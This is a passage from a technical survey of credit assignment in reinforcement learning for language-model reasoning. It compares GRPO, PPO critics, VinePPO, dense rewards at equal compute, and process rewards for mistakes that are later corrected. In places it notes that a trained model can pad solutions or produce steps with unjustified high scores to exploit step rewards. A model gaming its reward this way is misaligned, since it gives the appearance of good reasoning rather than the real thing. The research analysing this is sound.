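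The tokens of the bad step appear in five rollouts and receive a total of 3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −1, or −0.2 per rollout. The tokens of the good step appear in ten rollouts and receive a total of 9 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.8 = +1, or +0.1 per rollout. The shared opening sentence receives 12 × 0.2 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. These are the exact credits, even though all tokens within a rollout received the same advantage. Comparing rollouts that split at the same point in effect estimates the value of each branch.

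The estimate is this good only because the example's success rates match the true probabilities and because ten rollouts share one branch and five share the other. Real rollouts soon differ in wording. After a few hundred tokens, each is likely to have a unique text, so a later step has only one outcome from which to estimate its value. Similar steps in other rollouts can still push the model's parameters in the same direction, but less precisely. GRPO's implicit step-level credit is therefore most reliable near the start of an answer and least reliable deep in the reasoning, where much of the backtracking happens.

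### How λ decides whether a recovery counts

PPO usually calculates advantages by generalised advantage estimation. When later rewards count as much as earlier ones, as is common for language models, the formula is

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

where T is the length of the rollout, V is the critic's estimate and r is the reward, which is zero until the last token. Each δ is the change in the critic's estimate when the model adds one token. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count towards the current token's credit.

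At λ = 0, a token's credit is the immediate change it causes in the critic's estimate, which is exact if the critic is perfect. At λ = 1, all later changes also count in full. The intermediate estimates cancel, so the credit is the final reward minus the critic's estimate before the token. If the estimate before a mistake is 0.8 and the model recovers to earn a reward of 1, the mistake gets 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, the same as under trajectory-level credit.

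When λ is between 0 and 1, the credit a mistake receives depends on how soon the model recovers. With λ = 0.95, a change in value 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006. If the model rechecks 100 tokens after the mistake, almost none of the resulting +0.3 reaches the mistake, so its credit stays at about −0.2. PPO at λ = 0.95 would therefore penalise recovered mistakes in the way Moonshot feared, provided its critic were accurate, while PPO at λ = 1 would not.

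Even at λ = 1, a critic changes the credit of other tokens. Suppose a model has already found the right answer and the critic estimates its chance of success at 0.99. A third check of the same result then gets at most +0.01, whereas uniform credit would give it +0.2, like the rest of the rollout. A good critic could therefore reduce the noise from redundant checks without penalising useful ones.

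### Why critics failed on long reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* notes that with long chains of thought, a critic has difficulty predicting the final reward from an unfinished response, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. Early text becomes a weaker predictor of success as the model reflects more.

This makes the critic's task harder but not impossible, since a critic only has to estimate the probability that the model will reach a correct answer. A wrong intermediate result should receive a high value if the model usually corrects such results. But this probability changes as the model learns. Suppose the model now recovers from a bad step in 90% of cases, while the critic still estimates 60%. At a low λ, the critic would keep penalising a mistake that the model now almost always corrects. An outdated critic could therefore discourage false starts more than exact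 credit would, which gives Moonshot's concern some practical basis.

DeepSeek compared GRPO and PPO on MATH with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a model with 16 billion parameters that uses 2.4 billion of them for each token. At λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. At λ = 1, it came close to GRPO. DeepSeek still preferred GRPO because PPO needs this extra tuning and a second model of about the same size.

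Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) investigated such failures in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on a few dozen examples of the required format, then trained it with standard PPO on competition problems. Its responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The verifier did not score the reasoning or reward short answers, so they looked for the cause in the advantages.

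Yuan and colleagues found that the critic gave earlier tokens higher advantages than later ones, regardless of content. The critic had started as a copy of a reward model, which is common practice. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so the critic's estimates rose as a response got longer. The advantage formula counts each rise as an improvement, and early tokens have more rises after them to add up. The researchers conclude that this bias led the model to favour early tokens and stop sooner, before it could develop a long chain of thought.

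Their second explanation is about how the critic is trained. At λ = 0.95, the final reward also has a weight of only 0.006 in the critic's target 100 tokens before the end, and almost none 1,000 tokens before it. The rest of the target comes from the critic's own estimates. Information about the result can still travel back through these estimates over many updates, but only about 20 tokens at a time on average, and a long response contains thousands.

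VC-PPO addresses the two problems separately. Before reinforcement learning begins, it freezes the language model, samples responses from it and trains the critic on the actual final rewards. During reinforcement learning, it keeps λ = 1 for the critic's targets but uses a lower λ for the language model's advantages. With the pretrained critic, response length no longer collapsed.

In one comparison, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted after 100 steps. The critic's error fell quickly at first and then more slowly, and they think the critic didn't learn which tokens were useful until the slow phase.

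### Training runs with a working critic

Hu, Zhang and colleagues' *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used a critic from the start and still produced longer reasoning. They trained Qwen base models directly with PPO, using λ = 1, no penalty for drift and a reward that checked only the final answer. They initialised the critic from the base model with a random output layer, so it didn't inherit a reward model's preference for finished text. They updated the language model exactly once per set of rollouts, so the probability ratio was always one at the update and clipping had no effect.

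Rewards and response lengths grew at all four model sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues report that their largest model beat the one DeepSeek trained from the same base model on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and a set of graduate-level science questions, with a tenth of the training steps. But each of their steps used 8,192 rollouts. If DeepSeek used 512 per step, as it did for R1-Zero, Hu and colleagues generated about 1.6 times as many rollouts in total. Kou and colleagues later measured almost equal scores for the two models on MATH-500.

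Hu and colleagues looked for reflection using five markers: "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively" and "however". Around step 680, the reward, the average response length and the length of correct responses containing a marker all began to rise faster. When they read responses from before and after this point, the later ones seemed to contain more reflection. They also found that correct responses with a marker were longer than average throughout training, which they take as a sign that reflection uses extra thinking time. But as with DeepSeek's word counts, the difference could arise because longer responses contain more of every word.

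It is also hard to tell from their measure how common reflection was. Kou and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter model almost never wrote "wait", so nearly all the reflection counted in that model must come from other markers, including the ambiguous "however". The growth in response length is easier to establish, but part of it may come from the division by length that Liu and colleagues found in the code.

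Open-Reasoner-Zero shows that a model can develop longer reasoning while its credit varies within a rollout. It is a weak test of Moonshot's hypothesis because at λ = 1 a recovered mistake still gets positive credit. A lower λ is a stricter test, and Yuan and colleagues compared four settings while keeping λ = 1 for the critic's own training. The table's second column gives the credit for the bad step in the earlier example, assuming a perfect critic, a recheck 100 tokens later and a final answer 100 tokens after that. The other columns give Yuan and colleagues' results on AIME.

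| λ for the language model | Credit for the recovered mistake | Accuracy of single answers | Solved in at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.20 | 34.3% | 70.0% |
| 0.95 | −0.20 | 41.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.99 | −0.08 | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| 1.0 | +0.20 | 29.4% | 66.7% |

The three settings that would penalise the recovered mistake all scored higher than the one that would reward it. If these penalties had removed search the model needed, accuracy should have fallen. Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to less noise, which fits the identity. But they didn't count checks or backtracks, and responses were limited to about 8,000 tokens, so the model may have searched less and still scored higher. They also chose a lower λ partly to speed up training, and a longer run might narrow the gap.

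Finer credit can't be the only reason for these differences. With the same length limit, GRPO scored 35.8%, well above PPO at λ = 1, although the two give a mistake the same credit on average. The critic may have added errors through the way PPO used or normalised its estimates. Yuan and colleagues claim that using a different λ for the critic adds no bias to the update. Their derivation correctly removes the critic's estimate at the current token, but the critic's estimates for later tokens remain whenever λ is below one. Errors in those estimates can be very damaging, as their collapsed run illustrates.

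In the main comparison, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on the 2024 AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%. With 32 attempts per problem, they scored 73.3% and 70.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The two algorithms scored within a point of each other on science questions and programming problems, which made up little of the training data. So the critic mainly made single answers in mathematics more reliable, without reducing the range of problems the model could solve.

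A team with several of the same members went further in Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), *VAPO*, which makes seven changes to PPO, mostly to improve the critic's learning and balance exploration. They report that their model, again based on Qwen2.5-32B, outperformed both GRPO and *DAPO* on the 2024 AIME. This is good evidence that strong results on long reasoning don't require leaving out the critic. But because *VAPO* combines seven changes, its overall result doesn't show how much of the gain came from finer credit assignment.

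Researchers still disagree about what these critics learn. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) cite the strong results of critic-free methods as a reason to doubt how well value networks work, and estimate values by sampling continuations instead. Zhang argues that a critic's output is only a prediction that needs checking against actual continuations before anyone treats it as a measure of a step's contribution.

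In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao and Cheng (2025) argue from theory that even VAPO's critic must struggle to represent the distant consequences of a step and turn them into useful guidance, especially when the reward comes only at the end. This would be a serious weakness when the critic judges a false start that the model corrects thousands of tokens later. The critic could still improve accuracy, since even a rough estimate of the model's chance of success can remove much of the noise that a single final reward leaves in the update.

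## Dense rewards against outcome-only GRPO at equal compute

Rewarding individual steps requires extra labels or computation. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) relied on human labels, as did Uesato and colleagues. The step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model instead of annotators. More recent methods estimate a step's value from the model's own further attempts at the problem. These methods need no labels, but the extra attempts can take far more computation than the rest of the training.

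*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that dense rewards, also called process rewards, significantly improve reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Whether they do depends on what a comparison holds equal. A method that performs better after the same number of updates can still perform worse at equal compute if the other method makes ten times as many updates with that compute.

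### Valuing a step by sampling what follows

VinePPO, the method of Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces PPO's critic with direct measurement. A language model can resume from any point in its own text, so the method feeds a partial solution back to the model, samples K continuations and takes the share that reach the right answer as the value of that point. A step's credit is the change in value from its start to its end:

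$$\hat V(s_t)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\eta_k),\qquad \hat A_t=\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)$$

where s_t is the text before step t, η_k is one continuation and R is its reward of 1 or 0. If seven of nine continuations succeed from before a step and four of nine succeed from after it, every token in the step gets 4/9 − 7/9 = −0.33. The method then discards the continuations without training on them.

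Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked PPO's critic against near-exact values, each estimated from 256 continuations. By the end of training, the critic came within 0.05 of these values about 65% of the time, while estimates from nine continuations did so 70–90% of the time. For most of training, the critic's accuracy at identifying the best of five possible next steps was little better than chance. Its errors grew towards the end of a solution, perhaps because early steps resemble the training data and later ones vary more.

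VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods when training two models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on MATH and on grade-school word problems. Each VinePPO iteration took up to five times as long as a PPO iteration on the small model and twice as long on the large one. But VinePPO needed far fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time on the small model and two-thirds of the time on the large one.

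These speed-ups are relative to PPO. GRPO needs less compute than PPO because it has no critic to train. In the accuracy comparison, every method used 64 rollouts per question, and VinePPO apparently generated its continuations in addition to those.

### The same budget for every method

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared dense rewards with outcome-only GRPO at equal compute in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* They did 1,668 training runs on six Qwen and Llama models of up to 4 billion parameters, but tested dense rewards only on the four Qwen models. They measured compute both in generated tokens, including any that a method later discards, and in GPU-hours.

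They also preregistered each study, writing down its hypotheses and main comparisons before running it. The plans are in their own repository rather than a public registry, so readers have to rely on file dates to check the timing. By those dates, 27 of 34 plans were final before the main runs began, and most later changes affected only comments.

The main dense reward is a simplified version of VinePPO's. It cuts each response at five fixed positions, samples four continuations from each cut, and adds the change in estimated value across each segment to the ordinary GRPO advantage. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this Monte Carlo reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead of outcome-only GRPO after the same number of updates, but 14.3 points behind after the same number of tokens. In a repeat with twelve new random seeds, it was 14.9 points behind at equal tokens and 7.8 points behind at equal training time.

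The reversal comes from the continuations, which made up 91% of the tokens generated in the Monte-Carlo run. Within a budget of 12.25 million tokens, the Monte-Carlo reward allowed 50 updates and outcome-only GRPO allowed 584. The 91% share follows almost directly from the design. If the cuts divide a response into six equal segments, the portions left to generate after each cut are 5/6, 4/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, which add up to 2.5 responses. Four continuations per cut therefore add about ten responses for each one the model trains on, and 10/11 is 91%. In general, k continuations at every boundary between n equal segments require k(n − 1)/2 extra responses. With VinePPO's nine continuations, a solution in ten equal steps would require about 40.

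On average, exact credit and trajectory-level credit push a model in the same direction, so the benefit of finer credit should come mostly from less noise. Singh and colleagues estimated how much accuracy a single well-chosen update could gain after accounting for noise. An update with the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient as an outcome-only GRPO update, but it used about 11 times as many tokens, so it was only 0.145 times as efficient per token.

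Using fewer continuations should therefore help, because it saves many tokens and adds little noise. The repeat with twelve seeds tested this. The last three columns give accuracy relative to outcome-only GRPO, which made 599 updates in these runs.

| Continuations per cut | Share of tokens spent on them | Updates within the budget | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
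| 1 | 70% | 163 | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| 2 | 83% | 92 | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 4 | 91% | 50 | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The deficits are smaller at equal training time because continuations take little time per token. A GPU can generate them in large batches, and the model never trains on them. A run with four continuations per cut used its token budget in 0.14 hours, while outcome-only GRPO took 0.43 hours, most of it on updates.

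The 14.3-point deficit probably overstates how much worse dense rewards perform in general. These runs capped responses at 380 tokens, and 73% of the model's initial responses hit the cap before finishing. Part of what every run learned was to finish within the cap, and a run with 584 updates had far more chance to learn this. By the end, the cap still cut off 67% of responses under the Monte-Carlo reward with four continuations, but only 22% under outcome-only GRPO. With a cap of 768 tokens, which cut off 20% of responses at the start, the deficit at equal tokens was 6.6 points.

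### Cheaper variants and more time

The comparisons at equal training time stopped when the Monte-Carlo reward ran out of tokens. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another study, with the 768-token cap, in which four dense-reward variants trained for at least as long as outcome-only GRPO needed to use up its budget. None of them came out ahead:

- The Monte-Carlo reward with four continuations per cut trailed by 3.3 points.
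- With one continuation per cut, it trailed by 1.1 points, a difference small enough to be chance.
- A variant closer to VinePPO, which used the value differences alone as advantages and made four updates on each batch, also trailed by 1.1 points.
- A variant that trained on the continuations instead of discarding them trailed by 5.2 points, because processing them took up most of its time.

Making several updates on each batch helps when generating samples takes a lot of compute. In a small pilot, it raised accuracy with the Monte-Carlo reward by 7.7 points at equal tokens, but lowered accuracy with outcome-only GRPO by 5.9 points. Comparing the two methods with the same number of updates per batch can therefore favour one of them.

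Singh and colleagues also tried a learned critic, a simple regression that predicted success from the model's internal activations and needed no continuations. Over 24 seeds, one version finished 0.4 points behind outcome-only GRPO at equal tokens and another 0.7 points ahead. Fitting the critic increased training time by almost a quarter, and at equal time both versions were behind, by 1.2 and 0.7 points.

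In a three-seed pilot adapted from the step-by-step GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a fixed 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored the steps and no verifier checked the answer. Accuracy collapsed to 4.3%, against 40.8% for outcome-only GRPO, and the trained model almost stopped putting its answers in the required box. Adding the outcome reward didn't prevent the collapse. When the same reward model supplied only a baseline for the final reward, accuracy was about the same as with outcome-only GRPO.

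*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a weakness that may have contributed. The step scores are imperfect, so adding them up magnifies their errors, and the model can learn to produce steps with unjustified high scores. For this reason, PURE, one of the methods the paper covers, combines the scores differently.

### A good direction with a bad result

One way to vet a dense reward with less compute is to check whether its update points in a direction that raises accuracy. Singh and colleagues removed the part of each update that reweighting whole rollouts could also have produced. They then measured the cosine between the remainder and a separate estimate of the best direction, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The cosine averaged 0.84 for the Monte-Carlo reward and fell to about zero when they shuffled the reward's credits among the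 segments of a response.

A good score on this test didn't lead to good training. In runs with a higher learning rate and 32 updates, the Monte-Carlo credit was multiplied by a weight and added to the GRPO advantage. With weights of 0.25 to 1, final accuracy was within 3 points of outcome-only GRPO after the same number of updates. With a weight of 5, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, ending 12.4 points below outcome-only GRPO, even though the cosine stayed at 0.97 or higher throughout.

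The cosine measures direction but not distance. The high-weight runs moved about 30 times as far from the initial model as the low-weight runs, and their choice of tokens became much more random. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model over-optimised the dense reward. An estimate based on a few continuations may be a useful guide for small changes to the model but a poor one for large changes.

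### Choosing problems instead of crediting steps

Singh and colleagues then tested whether using compute differently would work better. For each update, their prompt filter drew 24 candidate problems and used the model's activations at the end of each question to predict its success rate on that problem. The model trained on the six problems with predictions closest to 50%, plus two chosen at random. Scoring the candidates took some GPU time but did not require generating any tokens.

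At equal tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The gains appeared again with new seeds and on 1,543 test problems the team hadn't used before. Choosing at random from the same 24 candidates gave no clear gain. The other four models didn't benefit significantly from the filter on the same range of problems.

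The filter helped when the model was likely to fail on most of the candidate problems, so that aiming for a 50% success rate meant choosing easier problems than average. This rule held in five of six preregistered tests. When the team aimed for a 25% success rate instead, the gain disappeared on both models. The rule fitted the results better than the usual argument for problems of middling difficulty, which is that their rollouts seldom all get the same reward. At a success rate of 50%, all eight rollouts in a group get the same reward less than 1% of the time, compared with 43% at a success rate of 90%. The filter did produce more groups with mixed rewards in every setting, but accuracy did not rise most where the share of mixed groups rose most.

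The gain mostly reflected faster early learning. On Qwen3-0.6B, it had largely disappeared after twice the token budget, and outcome-only GRPO with a doubled learning rate matched the filter. *DAPO*'s method of discarding groups whose responses all receive the same reward lost 1.8 points at equal tokens, because the model has to generate those groups before they can be discarded.

### Reported gains from dense rewards

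These results don't directly contradict those of Kazemnejad and colleagues, because VinePPO can be faster than PPO even if a related method is no faster than GRPO. The methods also differ. VinePPO places its cuts between reasoning steps, uses nine continuations and starts from models already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues describe their variants as adaptations, not reproductions.

PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues present in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoids continuations altogether. It builds on a result in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). A reward model normally produces one score for a whole response. If that score instead takes the form of a log ratio between the probabilities that two language models give the response, it splits into a sum over tokens:

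$$\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Here π_φ is the reward model and π_ref is a fixed reference model. Training π_φ only on whether final answers are correct therefore also yields a score for every token. PRIME updates the reward model on new rollouts throughout training and adds the model's token scores to the outcome reward.

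PRIME's scores require an extra pass over text the model has already generated, which adds GPU time but not tokens. A comparison at equal tokens would miss almost all of this extra compute. The learned critic in Singh and colleagues' study also added GPU time but not tokens, and it led by 0.7 points at equal tokens but trailed by 0.7 points at equal time. Singh and colleagues didn't train with PRIME itself. They ran the direction test on a similar log ratio, computed with the model being trained instead of PRIME's separate reward model, and found a cosine of about zero. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) accepts that such rewards take few resources and are easy to update, but considers their faithfulness to individual steps a weakness that needs fixing.

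The best case for finer credit at modest extra compute comes from agents, models that act over many turns in an environment. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) presents PROVER, a method that measures the value of only one short segment per group of rollouts. Another language model compares the successful and failed rollouts and proposes a segment that may have made the difference. PROVER then samples eight continuations from before the segment and eight from after it, and gives the segment extra credit if the success rate is higher after it.

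With a 4-billion-parameter model, PROVER averaged 64.4% across a household simulator, a shopping site and a question-answering task with a search tool. GRPO averaged 60.1%, and 59.8% with a matching number of extra rollouts, so more samples alone don't explain the gain. PROVER generated only 2–17% more tokens per update than GRPO. Choosing segments at random lowered PROVER's average to about 59.7%, so its success depended on picking the right segment. This fits a finding by Kazemnejad and colleagues that most steps in a solution hardly change its chance of success, which implies that measuring every step wastes most of the effort.

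But Jung and colleagues didn't match training time. Updates took 10% longer than under GRPO in the household simulator and 62% longer in the search task, and the token count excludes computation by the commercial model that generated the proposals. They report the spread across repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs. Their results with a smaller model resemble those of Singh and colleagues. There, two methods that estimated values at fixed or predetermined points averaged 50.5% and 42.4%, below GRPO's 54.1%.

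Zhang surveys 56 credit-assignment methods published since January 2024 and checks whether papers match budgets and report overheads, but declines to rank the methods across papers. Such a ranking would mix comparisons at equal updates, equal rollouts and equal time, and in Singh and colleagues' study, changing only which of these was held equal reversed the ranking.

### From short answers to long reasoning

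The responses in Singh and colleagues' study were far shorter than those in which researchers have studied search. R1-Zero could write up to 32,768 tokens even before DeepSeek raised its limit. A response of 380 tokens has little room for a failed attempt, a check and a new attempt. The Qwen3 models also ran with their long-reasoning mode switched off.

Longer responses could make dense rewards more or less worthwhile. With six segments and four continuations per cut, the extra compute per rollout equals that of generating ten responses, whatever their length. The noise from uniform credit tends to grow with length, so removing it might bring more than the 1.56-fold gain measured on short responses. Yuan and colleagues' critic beat GRPO on AIME with a limit of about 16,000 tokens.

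But each of the six segments in a 24,000-token response would be 4,000 tokens long. A single segment could contain a mistake, its discovery and its correction, and all of those tokens would get the same credit. Keeping segments at about 60 tokens, as in the 380-token runs, would require 400 segments. Even one continuation per boundary would add the equivalent of about 200 responses to every rollout.

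Singh and colleagues also measured accuracy but didn't count signs of search such as checks or backtracks, so the Monte-Carlo reward could have encouraged more or fewer of them than uniform credit did. Even if they had counted them, a difference between a run with 50 updates and one with 584 would be hard to interpret, because search might need more training to develop.

Their results suggest why uniform credit is so common, whether or not it helps models learn to search. A laboratory with a fixed budget has good reason to choose the method that achieves the highest accuracy within that budget.

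## How process rewards score a mistake that is later corrected

A process reward can measure whether a step is mathematically correct, whether it raises the model's chance of finishing correctly, or whether it takes the model further than any earlier step did. These measures usually give the same result in a solution without mistakes. They give different results when a model makes a mistake and then corrects it, so the choice between them matters for search. Moonshot's worry that finer-grained credit would discourage trial and error applies to some process rewards much more than to others.

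### Three ways to score one chain of thought

Take the earlier problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or by 5. Suppose that before a model writes anything, it has a 0.7 chance of solving the problem. It correctly counts 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, which raises its chance to 0.8. It then adds them to get 70, which lowers its chance only to 0.6 because the model often catches this kind of error. Next it notices that it has counted some numbers twice and subtracts the 10 multiples of 10, which raises its chance to 0.9. It then answers 60.

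| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Correctness | Change in value | Progress beyond the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct counts | 0.8 | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Total of 70 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Correction | 0.9 | +1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Answer of 60 | 1.0 | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Correctness scoring marks down the total of 70 even if the model later corrects it, and it gives the correction the same +1 as the routine counting. A model trained this way learns to avoid false statements but gets no extra reward for finding the ones it has made. After the mistake, a remark that 100 is even would earn as much as the correction. If the scores are added up, the model can also raise its overall score by padding the solution with such remarks.

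The change in value is the exact credit described earlier. The mistake gets a reward of −0.2 and the correction gets 0.3, the largest reward in the chain. These add up to 0.1, the same reward as a single step from 0.8 to 0.9. The rewards for the whole chain add up to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, however many steps it has. A useless remark therefore gets no reward, and making a mistake on purpose and then undoing it gets a total of zero. A check gets only as much reward as it adds to the chance of a correct answer.

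The best-so-far rule doesn't penalize the mistake, so the model can try a doubtful idea without losing reward. The correction earns only the 0.1 by which it beats the previous best of 0.8. Comparing each value with the previous best prevents the model from earning reward by returning to a value it has already reached. If the rule simply ignored negative changes in value, a model could fall from 0.8 to 0.6, climb back to 0.8 and earn 0.2 each time. The rule's weakness is that it still rewards chains that fail. A chain that rises from 0.7 to 0.9 and ends in a wrong answer earns 0.2, even though its changes in value add up to −0.7.

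The credit that a step's tokens receive can differ from the step's own score. Some methods, such as the step-by-step GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, also add the scores of all later steps. If each step is scored by its change in value, the mistake then receives −0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = +0.2 before normalisation, the same as under PPO at λ = 1. A rule that penalises a mistake can therefore still reinforce it if the model later recovers.

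### Labels that mistake recovery for correctness

Correctness scoring needs a label for every step. Many teams avoid the cost of human labels by sampling continuations from each step, as VinePPO does. In one version, a step counts as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. If each of eight continuations has a 0.6 chance of success, the total of 70 would count as correct more than 99.9% of the time. The label shows that the model can recover from the step, but not that the step is true.

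Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, corrected such labels by having a language model check whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly revised or rejected the step being labeled. If so, the continuation counted as a failure for that step. This raised the labels' F1 score against human labels, which balances false alarms against missed cases, by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on which model wrote the continuations. The largest gain, from 52.1% to 68.5%, was with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

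A reward model trained on the corrected labels was also better at finding the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score on a benchmark for this task was 44.3%, against 30.4% with the original labels. Further rounds of training, in which the reward model's own scores replaced labels that differed greatly from them, raised the F1 score to 57.4%.

The benefit was smaller when the reward model had to choose the best of eight solutions. With the original labels, its choices were right 71.5% of the time, slightly less often than a single answer generated by always taking the most probable token (72.7%). The final version reached 75.9%, about the same as taking the most common of the eight answers (75.8%).

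Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. This makes sense for a reward model that has to find errors, but as a training reward, the corrected label would penalize false starts more than the original did. It would mark down the total of 70 even for a model that always went on to fix it. They tested the labels on error detection and answer selection, which doesn't show how a model trained with these labels as rewards would search.

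### Correctness scores that spare reflection

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TP-GRPO, a method meant to score correctness without suppressing trial and error. A language model grades the steps of each solution. If the final answer is right, the grader first looks for the point where the solution identifies an error, often marked by "wait". It then traces the error back to its source and judges the steps in between. Reflective steps count as correct by rule, so the model being trained doesn't lose reward for discussing its own mistake.

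The method then merges neighbouring steps with the same verdict into one "thought". Each correct thought earns +r and each incorrect one −r. The divisibility solution becomes three thoughts, which add up to +r: the counts (+r), the total of 70 (−r), and the correction together with the answer (+r). A solution with no mistakes is a single correct thought, so it also earns +r. A solution with five mistakes earns the same if the model corrects each one. Merging removes the reward for padding, and a mistake and its correction cancel out in the total, at least before normalisation.

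The size of r depends on how well the model does on the problem:

$$r=\alpha\times\text{(share of the group's rollouts that are correct)}$$

where α is a constant. If one of eight rollouts is correct, r is α/8, so the final answer provides most of the signal and false starts cost little. If all eight are correct, r is α. Outcome-only GRPO would learn nothing from that group, but here the step rewards can still discourage the wrong turns inside successful solutions. He and colleagues want to protect exploration while a problem is hard and tidy up the reasoning once the model can solve it.

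A reasoning model normally ends with a short written solution based on its chain of thought. When that solution is wrong, the grader compares it with the chain of thought and penalises only the reasoning that ended up in it. The grader doesn't penalise ideas that the model tried but didn't use, since some of them may have been promising.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 gained 4.3 points on the 2024 AIME with 700 training problems and 6.0 points with 1,800. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.7 points with 1,070 training problems, which amounts to two more correct answers on the 30-problem test. According to He and colleagues, this was well above the results of outcome-only training. Both models had already learned to reflect by imitating R1, so the runs don't test whether search would emerge from a base model under this reward.

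### Rewarding progress

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) propose rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance of success, rather than by whether it is correct. They argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer.

They also reject the simpler option of rewarding the value itself, which would give the four steps of the example 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. This score depends on how promising the text already was before the step, as well as on how much the step helped. In one of their examples, a search guided by values keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raises it by 0.20, because the worse step started from a better position. Rewarding the value also encourages padding. If a model restates the question when its chance of success is 0.8, the extra step earns another 0.8.

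The reward also depends on whose chance of success it measures. If it measures that of the model in training, the reward adds nothing on average, because exact and trajectory-level credit have the same average effect. *Rewarding Progress* therefore has a second policy, called the prover, complete the partial solutions. The credit for step a in state s is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where Q^π is the trained model's own chance of success after the step, A^μ is the change in the prover's chance, and α sets the weight of the progress reward.

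The choice of prover determines how much a false start lowers the score. A prover that always corrects the double counting would be just as likely to succeed after the total of 70 as before it, so the mistake would score zero. If the prover never corrects it, its chance of success would fall to zero, and the mistake would be penalized by the full drop. A prover that can finish from anywhere, or from nowhere, is not very useful in general because it gives almost every step a score of zero.

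Giving the model in training several attempts, and counting a success if any of them is right, makes it a better prover. With K = 4 attempts, a rise in the chance of success from 5% to 10% becomes a rise from 19% to 34%, so early progress on a hard problem counts for about three times as much. This prover barely penalises mistakes that the model can usually repair. A fall from 80% to 60% becomes a fall from 99.8% to 97.4%, so the penalty for the total of 70 would be only 0.02 instead of 0.2. In the experiments in *Rewarding Progress*, values of K above 1 worked better, as long as they were not too large. Some useful provers were weaker than the model in training.

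The team trained verifiers to predict the prover's progress and tested them with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with these rewards was over 6% more accurate than with outcome rewards alone and five to six times as sample-efficient. The paper reports gains of only 1–2% from earlier automated process rewards. The trained models also solved hard problems that the starting model had failed to solve even with a very large number of samples. This suggests that reinforcement learning with a progress reward can do more than make existing solutions more likely. The sample-efficiency figure doesn't include the many continuations needed to train the verifiers.

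### Progress from one attempt to the next

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, apply a progress reward to long chains of thought. They divide the text into episodes at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which roughly separates one attempt from the next. To measure progress, they stop the model after an episode and make it answer immediately. The episode's reward is how much it changed the chance of a correct answer, and they add this to the usual reward for the final answer.

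Forcing the model to answer immediately makes a false start score worse than it does in the table. Just after writing a total of 70, the model would probably answer 70, even though it has a 0.6 chance of success if allowed to continue. The mistake would then receive a penalty much larger than 0.2, and the correction would receive a correspondingly larger reward. Scores also depend on where episodes begin and end. If the correction opens with "Wait", the correct counts and the mistake belong to the same episode and share one score.

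Qu and colleagues derive this reward from cumulative regret, which compares the model with the best possible strategy after every episode:

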